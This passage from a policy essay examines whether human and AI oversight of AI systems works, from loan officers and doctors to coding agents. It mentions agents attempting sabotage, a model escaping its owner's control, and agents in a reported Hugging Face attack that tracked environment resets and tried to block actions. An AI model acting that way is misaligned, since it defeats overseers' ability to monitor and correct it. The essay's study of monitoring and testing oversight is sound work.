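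Incumbents may also shape the rules. CSIS finds that modest state bills resembling existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Anthropic wrote its transparency framework partly as a recommendation to legislators. Companies can propose good rules, and regulators need developers' knowledge. But if developers also define the terms and choose the tests, a rule may require little more than what they already do. Martino Lena's proposal for a list owned by the regulator would partly address this problem.

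### Would developers move abroad?

A developer can avoid some rules by moving, but not those that depend on where it sells. The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic even though both are American companies. To escape such rules in the EU, a developer would have to give up its European customers, which usually costs more than filing a report.

The objection is stronger against rules on training or internal use. A developer could train a model with extensive latent reasoning in a country that allows it and use the model there for its own research. Customers elsewhere might never use the model, but they would still be at risk if it escaped its owner's control. A country that was alone in forbidding such designs could therefore lose the research while still facing much of the risk. This is a reason to start with disclosure and conditions on sale, which one jurisdiction can enforce, while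 seeking wider agreement on design limits.

Even a wide agreement could backfire if it collapsed. Suppose developers kept to readable reasoning for five years while computing power grew and researchers improved latent designs on paper. If one large country then left, its developers could apply all that computing power to the new designs at once, and capabilities might jump before anyone had learned to monitor them. Without the agreement, the change would have come earlier but more gradually. Supporters can reply that five years of insight into how models reason is valuable, and that researchers could use the time to study latent designs in small models. That reply holds only if someone funds the research, so governments that negotiate a limit should fund it from the start.

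## Checking that people can use what they are shown

A supervisor can push a lender towards a readable model, and the EU's AI Office can make a developer hand over its model's reasoning. Neither gains much if the people who read this material catch no more mistakes than they would without it. Researchers have tested whether seeing more of a model's workings helps people catch its errors, and the results are less encouraging than most rule-makers assume.

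### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear formula that used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some people saw the formula and its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two versions of the formula gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from what they were shown.

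People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Although the formula showed the cause of the mistake, people who could read it corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't.

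The likely explanation is information overload. In the last experiment, some people also saw a note saying that the apartment's layout was unusual, and the disadvantage of the readable formula practically disappeared. A lender could similarly tell its loan officers when an applicant differs greatly from the people in the training data, which might help them more than the whole scoring table.

The participants were laypeople and, at least in the first three experiments, received a flat fee however accurate they were, which may have affected the results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which easily understood explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice. People also used explanations more often when they earned more for good performance. The apartment experiments don't contradict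 Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid, where engineers studied readable models over a long project. Judging twelve apartments in one sitting is a different task, closer to that of a loan officer with a queue of applications.

### What the pooled studies find

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. To compare different tasks, they used a standardised difference, which is roughly:

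g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People working with an AI system did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When the same researchers tested bird identification, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That would be a problem for oversight, since organisations usually adopt a model because it outperforms their staff.

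Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated it in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. As in the 2024 review, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). In the update, however, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation.

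The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. The finding also covers only how people using AI compare with people working alone. People can improve on that measure just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right, which isn't the aim of an oversight rule.

### How a good explanation can make oversight worse

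*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation can reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance at the same time. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, reviewers accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% and 65%:

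good decisions without explanations: 80 × 70% + 20 × 50% = 66

good decisions with explanations: 80 × 85% + 20 × 35% = 75

wrong answers accepted: 20 × 50% = 10 without, 20 × 65% = 13 with

The reviewers make more good decisions overall, but they let through 30% more of the model's mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. As people received more detailed advice and explanations, the share of cases they handled well rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The whole gain came from people following the AI more often, and they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

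A reader who can't check an answer tends to judge the text that comes with it. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could not verify the AI's answers accepted more of them, right or wrong, when shown its written reasoning or an explanation produced afterwards. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. When a step was missing, they assumed it was too obvious to mention. A loan officer who reads "missed a payment in March" sees a sensible reason for refusal and may not check further.

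SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently, and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The first version of the researchers' paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The version published in August, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), reports that the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant. It also reports that explanations worked best for logic problems stated in words. This may be because readers can check such an argument line by line.

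One promising remedy is to give people arguments for and against the AI's answer. In the false-trust study, only this helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a study in which people discussed a question with a language model and then judged how likely its answer was to be right. If they had started at 50%, the average discussion would have raised their estimate to about 83%. Also showing people arguments for both answers reduced that figure to about 74%, but the study found no evidence that people using the model were more accurate than the model alone.

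AI advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost never withheld judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy helped only partly. A loan officer with AI advice might decide a doubtful application they should have passed to a colleague.

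People can use AI suggestions without often over-relying on them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz-style questions abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI. But over-reliance rose above 10% when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

### Experts and a failing system

Professional training gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

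*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system getting worse. Forty-eight doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% said without prompting that they had noticed the AI's advice getting worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

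Half of the participants had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a common recommendation for keeping reviewers alert. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady, but they still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. In the last ten cases, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had truthfully told everyone that the system was 96% accurate in validation, and this disclosure may have made the oversight worse. They suspect it led participants to doubt their own judgment before doubting the system.

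The sample was small and the malfunction was extreme. The participants did prevent harm, because they got more than half of the last ten cases right while the AI got none right, but the hospital would have done better without the AI.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

The AI Act's Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, the article doesn't yet apply to credit scoring.

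Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an effective overseer should catch. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that its provision on automation bias would be easy to enforce. To prove that bias affected a decision, an authority would have to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that. A lender could formally comply by showing its loan officers a slide about over-reliance once a year.

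In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such duties can do harm. Of the 41 policy documents he examined, twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise. The policies therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to use and shift the blame for its errors from the managers who chose it to the employees who operate it.

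His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said facial recognition hadn't failed, though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. A lender could likewise buy a poor scoring model, have an officer approve each refusal, and discipline the officer when a court finds the refusals discriminatory.

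Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it adds to the Act's other requirements rather than replacing them. Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A lender therefore can't escape the rules on accuracy and risk management by having an officer review the model's output. This answers part of Green's first complaint, but the lender can still blame the officer.

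*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) accepts that oversight is unreliable but argues that its quality depends largely on relationships between people, and less on how well one person is matched with one machine. On this view, an officer who doubts the model needs a colleague who will take the doubt seriously. Schlicker and colleagues similarly want hospitals and developers to monitor error patterns that no single doctor could see.

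Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that people can oversee it. The agency would test the oversight first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the public or an elected body would review the results. He adds that even perfect oversight wouldn't make an unjust use acceptable. His evidence against human oversight is strong, but he doesn't want governments to simply remove overseers, and the evidence supports testing each arrangement more than assuming that all of them fail.

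### Reading 50 million words a day

A loan officer can at least read every file. Suppose the coding agents at the software company handle 10,000 tasks a day and write 5,000 words on each, or 50 million words in total. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through:

250 × 60 × 6 = 90,000 words

50,000,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 556 readers

At £40,000 a year each, the readers would cost about £22 million a year. The assumed speed of 250 words a minute is normal for ordinary reading but too fast for checking code. Six people could read a random 1% of the tasks for £240,000 a year, and if a problem occurred in 300 tasks in a day, they would have a 95% chance of seeing it that day. But if the agents attempt serious sabotage once every ten days, as in the earlier example, the six readers would see an attempt only about once every 1,000 days, usually after the damage was done.

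People asked to approve risky actions in advance may not review them properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent designs give overseers few of the tools they need, and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight depends on. *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) relays the observation that after twenty requests for approval, people just approve. It suggests making fewer requests and keeping a short list of actions that always need a person.

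According to Neely, the share of agent sessions at Anthropic spent on managing other agents, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. As he notes, one company's internal figures are weak evidence for a general rule.

### When AI systems do the reading

The company could have an AI monitor read everything and send its six readers the most suspicious 1% of tasks. If that 1% includes 90% of sabotage attempts, the readers will receive a real attempt about every 11 days instead of every 1,000. They will also receive about 1,100 harmless tasks in those 11 days, so they could easily dismiss the sabotage attempt.

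AI readers can also be misled by plausible text. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged 57.8% to be correct. It accepted even more when it could also read the reasoning, perhaps because an argument can remain coherent after an early mistake. The finding concerns weak judges, so it is mainly a reason not to save money by using a weak model as the monitor.

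*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found a related problem in teams of agents. An agent that received a wrong answer from another agent often adopted it, even while citing the evidence against it. Making the agents reason step by step didn't reliably help. On one set of tasks, even the model that improved most gave up nearly half of the answers it would have got right alone. Someone who skimmed an agent's reasoning would see the relevant evidence and might assume the agent had weighed it properly.

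With an AI monitor between them and the agents, the six readers still know what the monitor looks for, how many planted attempts it has caught, and what happened in the tasks they read. They don't know why the agents did the other 9,900 tasks that day the way they did. This can be a sensible form of oversight, and auditors of large companies work similarly, by testing controls and sampling transactions. But a law shouldn't describe it as human understanding of the agents, and it should require evidence that the monitor works.

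The readers may also trust the monitor too much. If the agent's reasoning looks fine and the monitor agrees, the readers are in much the same position as the quiz teams that saw several AI systems agree. The company could check for this by occasionally sending them a planted attempt that the monitor has cleared.

### Familiar words with private meanings

Even a careful reader can misunderstand agents that write plain English. Baronchelli and colleagues, who also ran the guessing game in which groups of agents settled on their own names for objects, tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one simulated town, agents called a claim a "clean null" when they had tested it properly and found no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. To understand the code, a reader would have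 needed to know what the tool counted as a proper test.

Something similar happened in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent built a system called RESETWATCH to record when their environment was reset, and others used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions. A reader could guess roughly what these words meant, but not which actions a HOLD would stop.

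It isn't clear how long such meanings last. Most of the new names that Baronchelli and colleagues followed stayed local. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) points out that Moltbook's conversations don't change the underlying models and that the agents have no lasting shared memory to keep meanings stable. However, about half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks were still in use months later.

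Coding agents can preserve the meaning of a new label without remembering it, because they write it into files and tools that later agents use. The company could therefore automatically maintain a list of the new labels in its agents' code, with the rule or function behind each one, and show readers the relevant entries next to the transcript.

### A test with planted faults

A regulator can give reviewers cases with known faults to find out whether the required information helps them. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) already describes a similar check, a "forced error" mode in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether its staff notice. The guidance isn't binding, and it restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm someone.

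For the lender, the regulator could randomly divide loan officers into two groups. Everyone would judge the same 100 applications, 20 of which the model had got wrong in ways the testers knew about. Only one group would see the information that the rule requires. The results might look like this:

| | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions caught | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
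| Sound decisions wrongly challenged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Time per application | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |

False alarms rose by the same 20 points as the detection rate, so the officers may only have become more suspicious of applications in general. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, the information would have helped, though it would still have added two minutes per application. For 100,000 applications a year, that adds up to about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time employees.

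The test needs enough reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, each group must make about 90 independent judgments of faulty cases. One officer's judgments resemble each other, however, so they count for less. With 20 faulty cases per officer and a correlation of 0.1 between their judgments:

90 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 261 judgments, or about 14 officers per group

At the times in the table, the 28 officers would need about 233 hours in total. A large lender could spare that time, but it is a lot for a small one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that a checklist takes few resources but can approve oversight that doesn't work, while experiments need expertise and their results may not apply in other settings. It suggests combining the two. The regulator could, for example, have the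 provider run the full test once for each major version of a model and let small lenders rely on the result, adding only a short check of their own staff.

The usefulness of the result would depend on which faults are used and when they appear. The regulator should choose the faults, because a lender would pick ones that its explanations reveal. It should include faults that look reasonable, such as penalising people for a bank's technical failure. Real errors are often rarer than one in five, so some officers should work through a long run of sound decisions before the model starts to fail, as in the heart-sound study.

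Schlicker and colleagues propose judging success by whether people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. To apply these two standards, the regulator would need the model's score when it works alone and a third group that works without the model. An arrangement that meets neither standard isn't a safeguard, however much information the reviewers receive.

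For the coding agent, reviewers would read task records, a few of which would contain planted sabotage. One group would see only the agent's actions, another would also see its written reasoning, and a third would see the monitor's summary. If the third group caught as many attempts as the second in a tenth of the time, the company could reasonably rely on summaries. If it caught fewer, the regulator would know how much oversight was lost by saving time.

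Information that fails the test shouldn't count as a safeguard, and removing it from the reviewers' screens might even help them. The lender would still have to give refused applicants the reasons for the decision, because that duty doesn't depend on whether loan officers use those reasons well.
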